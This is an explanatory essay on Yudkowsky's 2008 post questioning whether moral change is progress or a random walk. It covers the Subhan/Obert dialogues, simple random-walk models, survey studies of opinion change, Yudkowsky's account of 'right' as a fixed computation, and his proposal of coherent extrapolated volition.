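# "Whither Moral Progress?": Is Moral Change Progress or a Random Walk?

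## What the 2008 post asks

Moral progress is change for the better in moral views or practice. Many people assume that history contains a good deal of it. Some of their ancestors kept slaves, denied women the vote or burned cats alive for entertainment, and hardly anyone now defends these things. Philosophers have been less sure. Confidence in progress rose and then fell, and according to the entry on progress in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has recently revived somewhat in moral and political philosophy, largely because social movements have won rights for marginalized groups while illiberal populism has unsettled democracies.

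People who judge the past by their current values will find that it falls short, and that more recent times tend to fall short by less. They would find much the same pattern if their values had come from a series of accidents, which raises doubt about whether the pattern shows moral progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, raised this doubt on the blog Overcoming Bias on 16 July 2008, in a short post called *Whither Moral Progress?* The post is seventeenth of thirty-eight in the index of his series *Metaethics*, which ran from June to August. He had opened the series on 20 June with *Heading Toward Morality*, where he wrote that several months of earlier posts had been leading up to the topic of morality. Metaethics deals with what moral words mean, whether there are moral facts and how anyone could know them, while ethics in the ordinary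 sense deals with which acts are right. One of the standard questions in metaethics is whether it makes sense to talk about moral progress at all. It is listed as such in *What is Metaethics?*, an introduction on LessWrong, the site that now hosts Yudkowsky's series.

### Moral facts, ends and means

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral anti-realists deny this. Some think that people who say "slavery is wrong" are expressing an attitude, while others think they are trying to state a moral fact but fail because there are no moral facts. A realist can define moral progress as moral views getting closer to the truth, but must still show that this has happened. An anti-realist must first explain what progress would be, since it is unclear what moral views would be getting closer to.

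Yudkowsky also relies on a distinction between ends and means. A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values as a means to something else. His example, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), is someone whose sister has pneumonia. This person wants to give her penicillin and wants her to live, and English uses the same verb for both. Yudkowsky separates them with a small model of a decision. A utility function U gives each outcome a number, here 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. A second function gives the probability of each outcome O after each action A: she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the outcomes, of utility times probability:

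EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

This comes to 0.9 for giving the penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it. The terminal values are in U. The instrumental values depend on the probabilities, which are beliefs about fact. Someone who started to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, without any change in U.

The distinction matters here because a change in factual belief is comparatively easy to call progress, since evidence bears on it. The formula has no comparable test for U. It takes a person's ends as given and has no step that revises them. If moral history consisted only of people learning which means serve their old ends, there would be little mystery about its direction. It is harder to say whether a change in the ends themselves is progress.

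It is hard to tell whether a given historical episode was a change of that kind. Yudkowsky treats a dispute over gun bans as mostly factual (does a ban raise crime or lower it?) and thinks a dispute over female circumcision is not really factual. But he also says that people cannot easily identify their own terminal values, because "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different sorts of belief. Historians are therefore unlikely to find it easy to identify the terminal values of people in the past.

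### Subhan and Obert

The July post follows up "Is Morality Preference?", Yudkowsky's 5 July dialogue between two invented characters, Subhan and Obert. Subhan holds that morality is nothing more than what people want, and Obert disagrees. Obert argues roughly as a realist would and Subhan as an anti-realist, though neither uses those labels.

Obert and Subhan come to the subject of history through a question about why people change their morals. Obert can describe such a change as a correction of one's beliefs about what is right. Subhan has to describe it as a change in wants, and Obert asks why anybody would want to change their wants. Subhan first replies that this rarely happens. In his example, someone who gives up on communism after studying Russian history still wants higher living standards and has only dropped a poor means to them. He challenges Obert to find a case where someone's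 terminal values changed.

Obert uses the treatment of women as an example. He says the Old Testament sets the death penalty for a woman who wears men's clothing and never explains how the rule benefits women. In his view, its writers did not care whether it did. (He overstates the penalty, since Deuteronomy calls the practice an abomination but prescribes no punishment for it.) Societies nevertheless moved from such rules to democracies in which women vote. He argues that they changed because people called the old treatment a great wrong, rather than just saying they preferred to treat women better. People who allege a wrong have to justify the claim, which they would not have to do for a preference.

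Subhan doubts that even this required new terminal values. He says that human psychology has had no time to evolve since ancient Greece, and that the Greeks felt empathy too, although speakers appealed to it less often. Even if terminal values did change, he says, that would show only that some events in the brain can alter what people want. Obert is appalled, and asks whether that is Subhan's account of the last three thousand years, including free speech, democracy, mass protests against wars and the end of slavery.

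Subhan replies with the argument that Yudkowsky took up eleven days later. In a random walk, chance decides each step, with no tendency in any direction. Someone who takes such a walk and compares all past states with the present one will see continuous "advancement" toward the place where they now stand. "Continuous" is a little too strong, since a random path also wanders away from its eventual endpoint along the way, but on average it does get closer. Subhan concludes only that a list of ways in which we compare favorably with the past cannot establish a trend when we judge by our own values, not that slavery ended by accident.

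Subhan then concedes, as Obert does not, that people's terminal values might shift in a consistent direction as they thought of more arguments, depending on which arguments move them. One could even regard a person as computing better and better approximations to a set of ideal wants, though Subhan finds this psychologically unrealistic. The ideals, and the rules for revising them, would still belong to the person who has them, just as a taste in pizza toppings does, even if the person has to try many toppings to discover the real favourite. This concession is important because it means that moral change could have a direction even if there were no moral facts independent of human minds. Yudkowsky's own eventual answer is closer to this possibility than to anything Obert says.

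That does not make Subhan Yudkowsky's spokesman. Yudkowsky had said that none of the characters in the previous dialogue, who argue over how to divide a pie, represented his views, and that their disagreement was meant to show the problem he was trying to solve. He added that it is futile to present answers to people who don't have the question. He repeated the disclaimer for Subhan and Obert at the start of the sequel, *Is Morality Given?*, on 6 July.

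In the sequel both characters run into difficulty. Subhan imagines Space Cannibals, aliens who think killing is fun and whom no fact or argument would ever persuade otherwise. Obert says they are mistaken, but when asked which step of their reasoning is wrong, he can only guess that they have a bad axiom. He eventually admits that morality as preference fits more easily into a universe of quarks. He still insists that wanting to murder someone does not make it right, that there are moral errors, and that there is moral progress. Subhan calls this an appeal to consequences. By the middle of July, moral progress was one of the few supports left for Obert's position, and he had never shown that it exists.

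### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky starts from Obert's examples and adds votes for women and the end of cat-burning as popular entertainment. He restates Subhan's point that a random walk will look like inevitable progress to anyone who measures only by difference from their current state, then looks for an answer to it.

One reply is that people do not automatically consider themselves as moral as anyone could be, since they can imagine descendants who are more moral. Yudkowsky asks for a specific case: can they imagine someone who knows that a particular thing is wrong when they themselves believe it is right? In the comments, he asks a reader to imagine a being with better ideals, not just one who lives up to the reader's present ideals more faithfully. He gives the example of chimpanzees, whose moral status he is unsure of. He finds it easy to imagine a future civilization that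 classes them as people and condemns the present one for failing to cryopreserve (freeze, in the hope of later revival) those that died in human custody.

The example is somewhat weaker than the question requires, because Yudkowsky is uncertain about the treatment of chimpanzees, rather than firmly believing it is right and still picturing a wiser being who knows it is wrong. Part of his uncertainty may also be factual, about what chimpanzees feel and understand, in which case the future civilization could share all his terminal values and just know more. Still, the reply has some force. People often suspect that some present moral views are wrong, and they couldn't coherently do so if "moral" just meant "like us, now".

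Yudkowsky adds that being able to imagine wiser descendants does not prove there has been any progress, because the expectation of future progress might come from the same illusion as the belief in past progress. He compares it to a chart of how much the past differs from the present over time. The line falls steadily, and someone who extends it without thinking about what it measures concludes that the future will be even less different from the present than the present is. This is a joke about extrapolation, though one reader took it for a slip and suggested a correction. The line falls toward zero only because the chart measures difference from today, and a difference cannot fall below zero. People who see the past as a long approach to their own values, and predict further moral improvement, may be making the same mistake.

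The natural alternative to measuring from the present is to name a standard. Perhaps moral progress means that people become more willing to help one another, and perhaps they have. Yudkowsky answers with a remark by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", that if everyone lived for others all the time, life would resemble "a procession of ants following each other around in a circle." The image is funny because people normally help each other with something, and if everyone's only purpose were to serve other people's purposes, there would be nothing to help with. Yet if moral progress just means more help, this procession is the highest point morality can reach.

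The joke relies on the open question argument, which the philosopher G. E. Moore published in 1903. Moore argued that whatever other property we use to define "good", we can still sensibly ask whether a thing with that property is good. If the definition captured the word's meaning, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and since it isn't, the definition fails. In the same way, a person who is told that everybody now helps others all the time can still sensibly wonder whether this is moral progress. Obert had already used the argument against Subhan by asking what makes it right to follow human preferences.

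Moore's open-question argument shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they could still refer to the same thing. A chemist in 1780 could sensibly have asked whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and it was. This objection doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's conclusion, which is only that people have some notion of moral progress beyond "helping others more often", since they can use it to question that definition. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, are similarly cautious because humans are fallible. They argue that people who may be wrong about what morality demands should be wary of any account of moral progress that permanently fixes its content.

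Yudkowsky tested other definitions the same way in the comments. He asked a reader who grounded morality in happiness whether it would by definition be moral progress if direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure center kept everyone blissed out all the time. When another reader credited technology, Yudkowsky asked whether technology's effects on a society are progress by definition, or whether technology only tends to cause progress. The second option is more plausible, but it doesn't answer the original question, because identifying a cause of progress doesn't define progress.

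The last step concerns democracy. Suppose that moral progress simply is the spread of democracy. Before the first democratic civilization, people had no notion of democracy as a good thing, so they cannot have invented it by aiming at that ideal. They may have blundered into it, in which case moral progress began with luck and again looks like Subhan's random walk. Or something they already cared about, such as fairness or resentment of tyrants, may have led them there, just as the people who first put wheels on a cart were trying to move loads, not pursuing the ideal of the wheel. This second possibility makes the invention of democracy intelligible, but democracy now looks like a means, or at least like the product of some older standard, and that standard needs explaining. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty for a reader who had pointed to the long decline in violent death. He claimed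 that early societies had no idea of reducing violent death to zero, and asked by what mechanism they acquired it.

Examples of moral progress are therefore easy to find and settle very little. Anyone can point to a moral disagreement between past and present, or disagree with the present and claim that the future will agree with them. Yudkowsky asks his readers to do two harder things. The first is to show directionality, a consistent tendency in how values change, on the meta-level, meaning in the process by which people come to hold moral ideals rather than in the ideals themselves. The second is to explain how this directionality is implemented, or how people go from not having a moral ideal to having it.

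Someone could meet one of these demands without the other. A historian might document a steady trend without knowing what drives it, and a psychologist might know how people pick up new ideals but find that the process leads nowhere in particular. Meeting both demands may not be enough either. If a society grew steadily more cruel and its scholars could explain why, it would have a direction and a mechanism but no moral progress. A complete answer also needs a reason to call the direction good, and that reason can't depend on the values people happen to hold at the end.

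Yudkowsky withheld his own answer. He wrote that he had ideas about the question and that some readers knew them, and he asked those readers not to link to the ideas in the comments or quote them under his name for at least 24 hours. On 29 July he published *The Meaning of Right*, which he described as the culmination of the long series.

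## How a random walk can look like progress, and how to test for direction

A small calculation makes Subhan's remark about random walks precise. Suppose that a society's morality consists of d separate values, and that each is a number, such as the weight people give to obedience or to racial equality. In every period each number moves up or down by a chance amount, independently of the others and of its own past. The steps average zero and have standard deviation s. The variances of independent steps add up, so after t periods a value typically lies about s√t from where it started. To compare the whole society at two dates, square the gap in each value and add the squares. The expected squared distance between dates t periods apart is

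E[D²] = d · s² · t

As a historian moves forward from the remote past, t shrinks and the society seems to approach the present, even though every step was random.

With 26 values on a scale from −1 to +1 and s = 0.1 per decade, the expected squared distance from the present grows by 0.26 for each decade further back. Its square root, the typical distance, is about 2.8 at 300 years ago, 1.6 at 100 years ago and 0.5 at 10 years ago. These figures ignore the ends of the scale. If values bounced back when they reached +1 or −1, the line would be somewhat less steep and would level off at about 4.2 in the distant past, but it would still fall toward today.

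The formula depends only on the gap between two dates, so no date is special. Someone in 1726 would have found the society of 1426 about 2.8 away from their own values and that of 1626 about 1.6 away, and could have concluded that history had been leading up to 1726. After 1726, society would have moved away from those values at the same rate, and by 2026 it would typically be 2.8 away. If the model were right, society would also move away from today's values as fast as it seemed to approach them.

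In a random walk, societies seem to approach present values smoothly only when many values are compared. With a single value, the society of 300 years ago is farther from the present than the society of 100 years ago only about 70% of the time. With 26 values, it is farther more than 99% of the time, because chance variations in the separate values largely cancel out. People who compare themselves with the past on slavery, torture, women's rights and two dozen other matters would therefore see a steady trend even if each attitude had changed at random.

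The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also uses 26 values in his blog outline *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025). He compares the random walk with a rival theory, that cultures slowly approach the objectively best values. Under the rival theory, the best settings are what he calls "magnetic". If the best setting for a value is +0.8, cultures near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and cultures at −0.6 should move toward it, with setbacks on the way. Under the random-walk theory, no setting is hard to leave, and trends are temporary and go in both directions. He suggests surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia to see which pattern holds.

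One of Schwitzgebel's readers pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which a step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, would look like an arc even though chance had picked the direction. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said this was why comparisons between cultures might be a better test than the history of any one culture. Momentum could keep a single society moving in one direction for centuries, but it wouldn't make separate societies more likely to move in the same direction as each other.

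### Karnofsky and the graph

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, urged people to make ethical choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Critics objected that moral change may be a random walk, that future people will simply have different views, and that calling past changes progress is circular. Karnofsky replied in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that by progress he meant the changes his readers themselves consider progress, not whatever changes happen to come. Readers might consider a change progress because it brings people closer to an objective truth or because it results from better knowledge and reasoning.

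A reader replied with a graph of several random walks in many dimensions, plotting each one's distance from its own 10,000th step. Every line falls toward zero. The reader did not think morals really change by chance, and sketched a different process in which moral ideas compete. Some ideas spread because they sound good, and others because they help people solve practical problems, make them happier or lead them to have more children. If growing wealth has made sounding good matter more, the process may have produced real improvements so far and still go wrong later. In that case, there would be no general reason to defer to the moral judgment of future societies.

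Karnofsky answered that he had called particular changes progress, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, but had never called today's society better overall. By "progress" he meant roughly that he endorses these changes and wants more like them. He also wanted to know what he would think after doing the kinds of things he expects to lead to progress, but he did not plan to defer to his future self.

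The graph doesn't count against this answer, which doesn't infer progress from a trend. But the answer relies on present endorsement to pick out the good changes, and the random-walk objection applies to that reliance. The reader conceded that they may have misread him, then asked which processes of moral change deserve trust and admitted having no clear list.

The exchange also shows that "random walk" can mean two things. In a 2011 LessWrong thread about an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a reader asked people to distinguish them. The first meaning is that moral change depends on chance, with a step equally likely in either direction. The second is that it has definite causes but approaches no limit, or approaches one very far from present values. The competition between moral ideas would be an example of this second kind, which is drift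 with a steady cause. A statistical test for direction can rule out chance steps but not this kind of drift, because the drift may have a consistent direction.

### Tests that readers proposed

In the comments on *Whither Moral Progress?*, a reader called Sebastian proposed following moral judgments that have changed, from as early a date as possible, and counting how often they reverse. A random walk should reverse more often than a process with a direction. Another reader, Nick, objected that people may avoid going back to views they have rejected. Their morals could then move in an arbitrary direction with very few reversals.

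Counting reversals is also a weak test for direction. If each step is equally likely to go up or down, half of all steps reverse the one before. If 60% of steps go one way, the share of reversals is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Detecting that two-point difference from chance at the usual 5% level takes roughly 2,400 steps. At one step per decade, that is 24,000 years of history for one value, or over 900 years for each of 26 values taken together. Counting net movement takes only about 100 steps, because the share of upward steps is 60% instead of 50%. But the researcher must choose the value and its direction in advance, because someone who looks through history for whatever has moved furthest will always find a value that seems to have a direction.

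A reader called Nominull proposed that a later moral view is progress over an earlier one if people on both sides would agree, after hearing the arguments, that the later one is better. An advantage of this test is that it gives people in the past a say. Nick asked whether "people" meant everybody, and what would count as the right way of thinking about the arguments.

An experiment suggests that his questions matter. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, recorded how far 375 respondents agreed with positions on nine moral issues before and after reading short arguments, with a control condition that offered none. They wrote two arguments for each position, one appealing to what psychologists call "individualizing" concerns (harm or fairness) and one appealing to "binding" concerns (loyalty, authority and purity). The results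 supported their hypothesis that individualizing arguments persuade both liberals and conservatives, while binding arguments persuade conservatives. The outcome of a persuasion test would therefore depend on who takes part and which arguments they hear. Most people in medieval Europe may have found arguments from purity and authority compelling, but we can no longer test this.

Another proposal was to bring two societies with different moral codes together and count how many people convert each way. The best code would be the one that gains converts and then stops changing. But people convert for many reasons. A different reader had already noted that conquerors pass their morals on to the conquered, so a count taken in Mexico after the Spanish conquest would have favored the Spanish code because of Spain's military power.

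A later commenter offered a version without conquest. A person of today sent to the Dark Ages would be horrified by serfdom and torture, while a person from that time brought here would be surprised, but not horrified, that society holds together without them. The commenter reasoned that defenders of these practices mostly called them necessary. If this is right, the asymmetry is real, and part of the change would be the factual discovery that order survives without torture. But the visitor from the past might well be horrified by other things, such as heretics preaching openly.

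A reader called Paul suggested a test that doesn't depend on present values. He wondered whether people have fewer circular preferences than they used to, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A decline in these would be a direction on the meta-level, as Yudkowsky had asked for. But as Paul saw, the rule against circles doesn't determine which of the three preferences to reverse. Two societies could both become more consistent and end up with opposite morals.

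### What surveys show

Researchers have since tested for direction in opinion surveys, which cover decades rather than millennia. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues theorize that most people respond to arguments about harm and fairness, while fewer respond to arguments about loyalty, authority or purity, so opinions that the first kind supports should gain ground. In 2019 they applied this theory to 44 years of American polls on 74 issues. Jansson and Strimling report that the balance of harm and fairness arguments for or against a position explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, and that the other kind explained little. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says that this balance is why support for gay rights rose so quickly. Opinion on euthanasia and pornography has moved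 more slowly because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

A later study by the group includes the random walk itself as one of the models. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, write the share of the public that holds an opinion as y and model its change as

logit(yₜ) = logit(yₜ₋₁) + c + ε

Here logit(y) is log(y / (1 − y)), which keeps the share y between 0 and 100%. The term ε is a chance step that averages zero, and c is a constant push. If c is zero, opinion follows a random walk and the best forecast is no change. The researchers compared that forecast with two others for 63 opinions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. For one, they estimated c from each opinion's past trend. For the other, they estimated c from the opinion's "argument advantage", which they measured by asking people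 which arguments support the opinion and which support its opposite. The table gives each forecast's mean squared error for 2018, in squared percentage points.

| Forecast made from data up to | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| 2012 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| 2014 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| 2016 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

The random walk was the least accurate forecast from every starting year. Over eight years, its typical error was about 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the forecast from arguments. These were forecasts of a year that had already passed, and the team collected the ratings of arguments after 2010, so the comparison favors the theory more than a true prediction would. The forecast from past trends does not have that problem, and it also beat the random walk.

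Opinion in a single country may just have momentum, as Schwitzgebel pointed out, so one country can't settle whether moral change has a direction. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 33 issues in 94 societies, using surveys going back to the 1980s. They randomly split the societies into two halves 300 times and compared which norms had changed in each half and how fast. The correlation between halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. Changes in an earlier and a later period correlated at 0.66 across 25 issues. Argument advantage, which they measured in Greece and the United States, correlated with worldwide change at 0.63. The odds that a person thinks homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled every ten years, but acceptance of adultery and lying fell, so people did not become more permissive on every issue.

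Separate random walks would not produce such agreement. But countries copy one another and share films, trade and international organizations, so the societies are not independent pieces of evidence. Forty years is also short enough that the shift could be a worldwide swing that later reverses.

If values are magnetic in Schwitzgebel's sense, we would expect societies to grow more alike, at least eventually, but so far they have not. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread of national averages grew for 27 of the 40 values they studied. It rose by 141% for the justifiability of homosexuality and by 42% for the importance of obedience in children. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while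 in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Neighboring countries, however, became more similar.

Societies that follow independent random walks tend to diverge, but so can societies that move in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. If every country were moving toward the same point, the spread would widen while the leaders moved ahead and shrink as the others caught up. Jackson and Medvedev found that divergence has slowed, which fits that account but doesn't establish it. Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience does not fit that account well.

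Everyday manners show a mixed pattern too. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of ordinary behavior and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. People had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts. The evidence as a whole counts strongly against pure chance in recent decades, but we can infer little from it about the three thousand years that Obert had in mind.

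### The expanding circle

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post thought the long-run direction was a widening of moral concern, from family to tribe, then to nation, then to all of humanity, and now, for some people, to animals. The philosopher Peter Singer is known for this idea of an expanding circle. It covers many of Obert's and Yudkowsky's examples, including the end of slavery, votes for women and the end of cat-burning.

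Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, objects in "The Narrowing Circle" that the moral circle has also lost members. Many societies recognized serious duties to gods and dead ancestors, and most modern people in the West give these little or no weight. Someone who counts only the additions will find expansion even if the circle has not grown overall.

A commenter replied that, as far as anyone can tell, neither gods nor dead people exist, so the circle has gained women, minorities and cats without losing anything that exists. This works fairly well for gods. A person who stops sacrificing to Zeus because they no longer believe he exists has changed a factual belief and need not have changed any terminal value. The reply works less well for ancestors, who did exist. People who agree that the dead feel nothing still disagree about whether a promise to a dying parent binds after the funeral,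 which is not a question about what exists.

The reply is also a problem for those who see the expansion as a change in ends, because if losses from the circle are merely factual corrections, some of the gains may be too. One reader, Paul Gowder, imagined people who had always thought that beings with minds like their own deserve equal treatment, and then learned that some group has such minds. Nick answered that values must have changed as well, because most people now believe that no fact about a person could make it right to enslave them.

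The moral circle has sometimes shrunk even among people who plainly exist. In the 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues, support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens declined, although harm and fairness arguments favor it. This decline was the clearest failure of their theory. They suggest that rising migration made people worry about its economic and social consequences, which the theory leaves out.

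### Why direction is not enough

If historians did establish a consistent direction over many centuries, some philosophers would take it as evidence of moral truth. Michael Huemer, for example, argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that values have become more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. A character in the dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) replies that the West spent some five hundred years colonizing before it spent fifty decolonizing. An observer in 1750 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that colonialism was an objective moral truth.

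That observer could point to a real trend and explain it by ships, guns and profits. A modern observer can likewise point to a real trend and explain it with the argument theory. In the mathematical version of the theory, people now and then hear an argument for someone else's opinion. Conservatives are equally likely to switch in either direction, while liberals switch more readily toward the opinion favored by individualizing arguments, which appeal to harm and fairness. That asymmetry is enough to move the whole population. The equations include no term for whether the favored opinion is correct. If everyone responded to arguments from purity and authority, and only some people responded to arguments from harm and fairness, opinion would move toward whatever purity and authority support, under the same equations.

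A defender of progress can answer that morality is really about harm and fairness, so people who respond to them are responding to the right things. That may be true, but it is a moral claim, and measuring the trend cannot establish it.

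## Yudkowsky's answer and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky thinks people can examine their values only with the values they already have, and that this is no reason to give those values up. He does not try to justify moral claims from outside morality. He answers the July question across several posts from the following weeks, and some of the links between them are inferences.

### Where a new ideal can come from

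The next post in the series, *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, is a dialogue about how natural selection, a process without feelings, produced minds capable of love. It argues that a complex pattern must have a cause that is not already that pattern, so love must first have come from something that is not love.

One speaker asks how this could explain Gandhi, who tried to serve all of humanity whether or not it served him. The other replies that people can argue about the general question of what should be done, and that they bring to it a built-in sense of fairness, a concept of duty, empathy and a liking for simple moral rules. Some ideas also spread better than others. Together these can lead people to the rule that one should not hurt anybody, even though none of them contains that rule.

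The dialogue never mentions democracy or moral progress, so applying it to the puzzle of the first democracy is an inference. Suppose a city's soldiers complain that their king keeps sending them into pointless wars. They want a say only in whether to go to war. Somebody asks why the oarsmen, who run the same risks, should not have a say too, and nobody can think of a reason that seems fair. After enough such disputes, "everyone should have a voice" is a simpler rule than the list of exceptions, and people who grow up with it come to value it for its own sake. In this story, the steps toward democracy are not random, even though nobody is aiming at it.

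This is a mechanism of the kind Yudkowsky had asked for, but it doesn't establish a direction. One speaker fairly complains that the account could explain any human behavior. Duty and a taste for simple rules could also lead people to "obey the king in everything". Predicting where the process leads would require knowing which arguments move people, and how strongly.

The dialogue also raises a version of the random-walk objection about evolution. One speaker marvels that evolution happened to produce creatures who care about beauty and altruism. The other sees no coincidence, because those creatures judge evolution by the values it gave them. Yudkowsky thus accepts about evolution roughly what Subhan said about history, so he needs a reason to treat the two differently. The best available reason is that natural selection changes values through births and deaths, whereas an argument changes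 a person's values by appealing to other values the person already holds.

### Rightness as a fixed computation

*The Meaning of Right* makes arguments part of what "right" means. Yudkowsky starts from a child tied to railroad tracks. If it is right to save the child, it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, to pull the string that flips the switch, and to press the button that pulls the string. Someone who keeps asking why will eventually hear "so that the child lives", and the chain of consequences ends there. But people still argue about general rules, such as whose lives count. His usual example is slavery. He supposes that slaves' lives once counted for nothing, that in the earliest times nobody even tried to argue that slavery was good for the slaves, and that their lives somehow came to count.

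Yudkowsky identifies "right" with a very large computation that covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, whether justice was done, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would sway a person who heard them. Nobody can write it out in full, so people's present values only approximate those they would hold after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

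The computation is also fixed. Yudkowsky imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill, but it would not be right, because by "right" he means a computation that depends on whether anyone died, not on what he wants at the time. He compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. Seventeen objects divided into fives leave two over, and that isn't a matter of opinion even though no object has a "2" written on it.

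The pill changes what a person wants without giving any reason the person would have accepted beforehand. A random walk in values would be like everyone taking a weak version of the pill every decade. An argument, by contrast, works through the computation, which determines what counts as an argument. Yudkowsky's account implies, though he does not say so, that moral progress is change that brings people's views closer to what the computation would yield, and drift is change that does not.

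A fixed standard also changes how a random walk looks. Let v be a society's d values, v* the values that its computation would yield, and s the typical size of a chance step. After t periods,

E[|vₜ − v*|²] = |v₀ − v*|² + d · s² · t

On average the society moves away from the standard, even though it seems to approach its own present values. The exception is a scale with ends, where a society tends to get closer if it began further from the standard than a random setting would be. Progress and a random walk would therefore be easy to tell apart if historians could measure distance from v*, but nobody knows v*, so they can only measure distance from the present. Yudkowsky has explained what progress would be, but he hasn't shown that any has occurred.

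Yudkowsky's account of slavery also depends on whose computation he means. He wants to say that our ancestors were mistaken to think they should enslave defeated enemies. This was an error by their own standards only if some argument would have changed their minds. He has some grounds for expecting that one would have, since he thinks that humans share most of their psychology. If three people find a pie, for example, all of them will think of giving each a third. He does not extend this to every possible mind, and a machine that wanted only paperclips would be unmoved. If no argument could have persuaded some ancient slaveholders either, abolition was right in our sense of the word but did not correct any error of theirs. His view of abolition therefore rests on an empirical guess about how they would have responded to arguments.

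### Being wrong about one's own morality

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that the theory leaves no room for moral disagreement. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they contradict each other. But if Bob is only reporting what his own morality forbids, Sally can agree with him and add that hers allows abortion.

Yudkowsky replied on 10 August 2008 that Bob may be wrong about what his own morality forbids. He had not meant a list of Bob's opinions. He meant something more like a short program with a vast output, and gave the example of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, that has only six states but prints over 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Bob could misjudge the output in several ways:

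- He may have his facts wrong, for example by believing that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting this might change his instrumental values but not his terminal ones.
- He may have missed an argument. If he formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, a better understanding could lead him to different rules about which beings matter for their own sake.
- An influence that he would disown may be at work. He may regard his Christian upbringing as irrelevant, and yet it may still tilt his judgment without his noticing.
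- He may be mistaken about metaethics. If he thinks that God's word makes things right or wrong, he may adopt rules that he would otherwise reject.

Arguments a person has missed matter most for the July question of whether moral change is progress or a random walk. Unlike the expected-utility formula, Yudkowsky's theory can count a change of ends as a correction, because it treats the ends a person professes as a guess about the output of the computation.

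Sally and Bob each believe that most humans would come to agree with them given the same facts and arguments. If their moralities do give the same answer about abortion, their disagreement is real and at least one of them is wrong. If their moralities differ fundamentally, they are mistaken even in thinking that they disagree. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes pencils do different things, but they don't disagree about anything. Yudkowsky considers it extreme to say that two humans differ in this way.

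The reply deals with the objection as Chappell first put it, since people who share a standard can disagree about what it implies. He later made a stronger objection, that two people could know every fact and every consequence of their values and still disagree about what they have reason to do. People can also doubt whether even their own fully extrapolated wishes are on the right track. The theory allows for neither the disagreement nor the doubt, and Yudkowsky's defenders accept this because they think there is no moral standard outside minds for such people to be wrong about. That is a serious defect only if morality has to meet a standard beyond human minds. But the theory does have a drawback when applied to history. Where Roman and modern moralities differ in their fundamental values, one simply replaced the other, and modern people who call the change an improvement are again judging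 it by the values they ended up with.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had already used the idea of extrapolating people's values in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he asked what a very powerful AI should try to do. He distrusted any list of moral principles its programmers might write, because the principles could be wrong in ways that only later generations would notice. He proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agree.

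Yudkowsky illustrates this with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of what Fred "wants". Yudkowsky also extrapolates people's conversations with one another, because someone who thought alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

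The further the AI extrapolates, the less it can rely on the result. A person's future wishes may be unpredictable, contradictory, or too remote for their present self to understand. Different people's wishes may also conflict. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Blocking an action should take less agreement than ordering one. Where the future depends on decisions people have yet to make, the AI should leave their options open. He soon came to think that these rules of coherence and influence might not belong in the starting design, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite.

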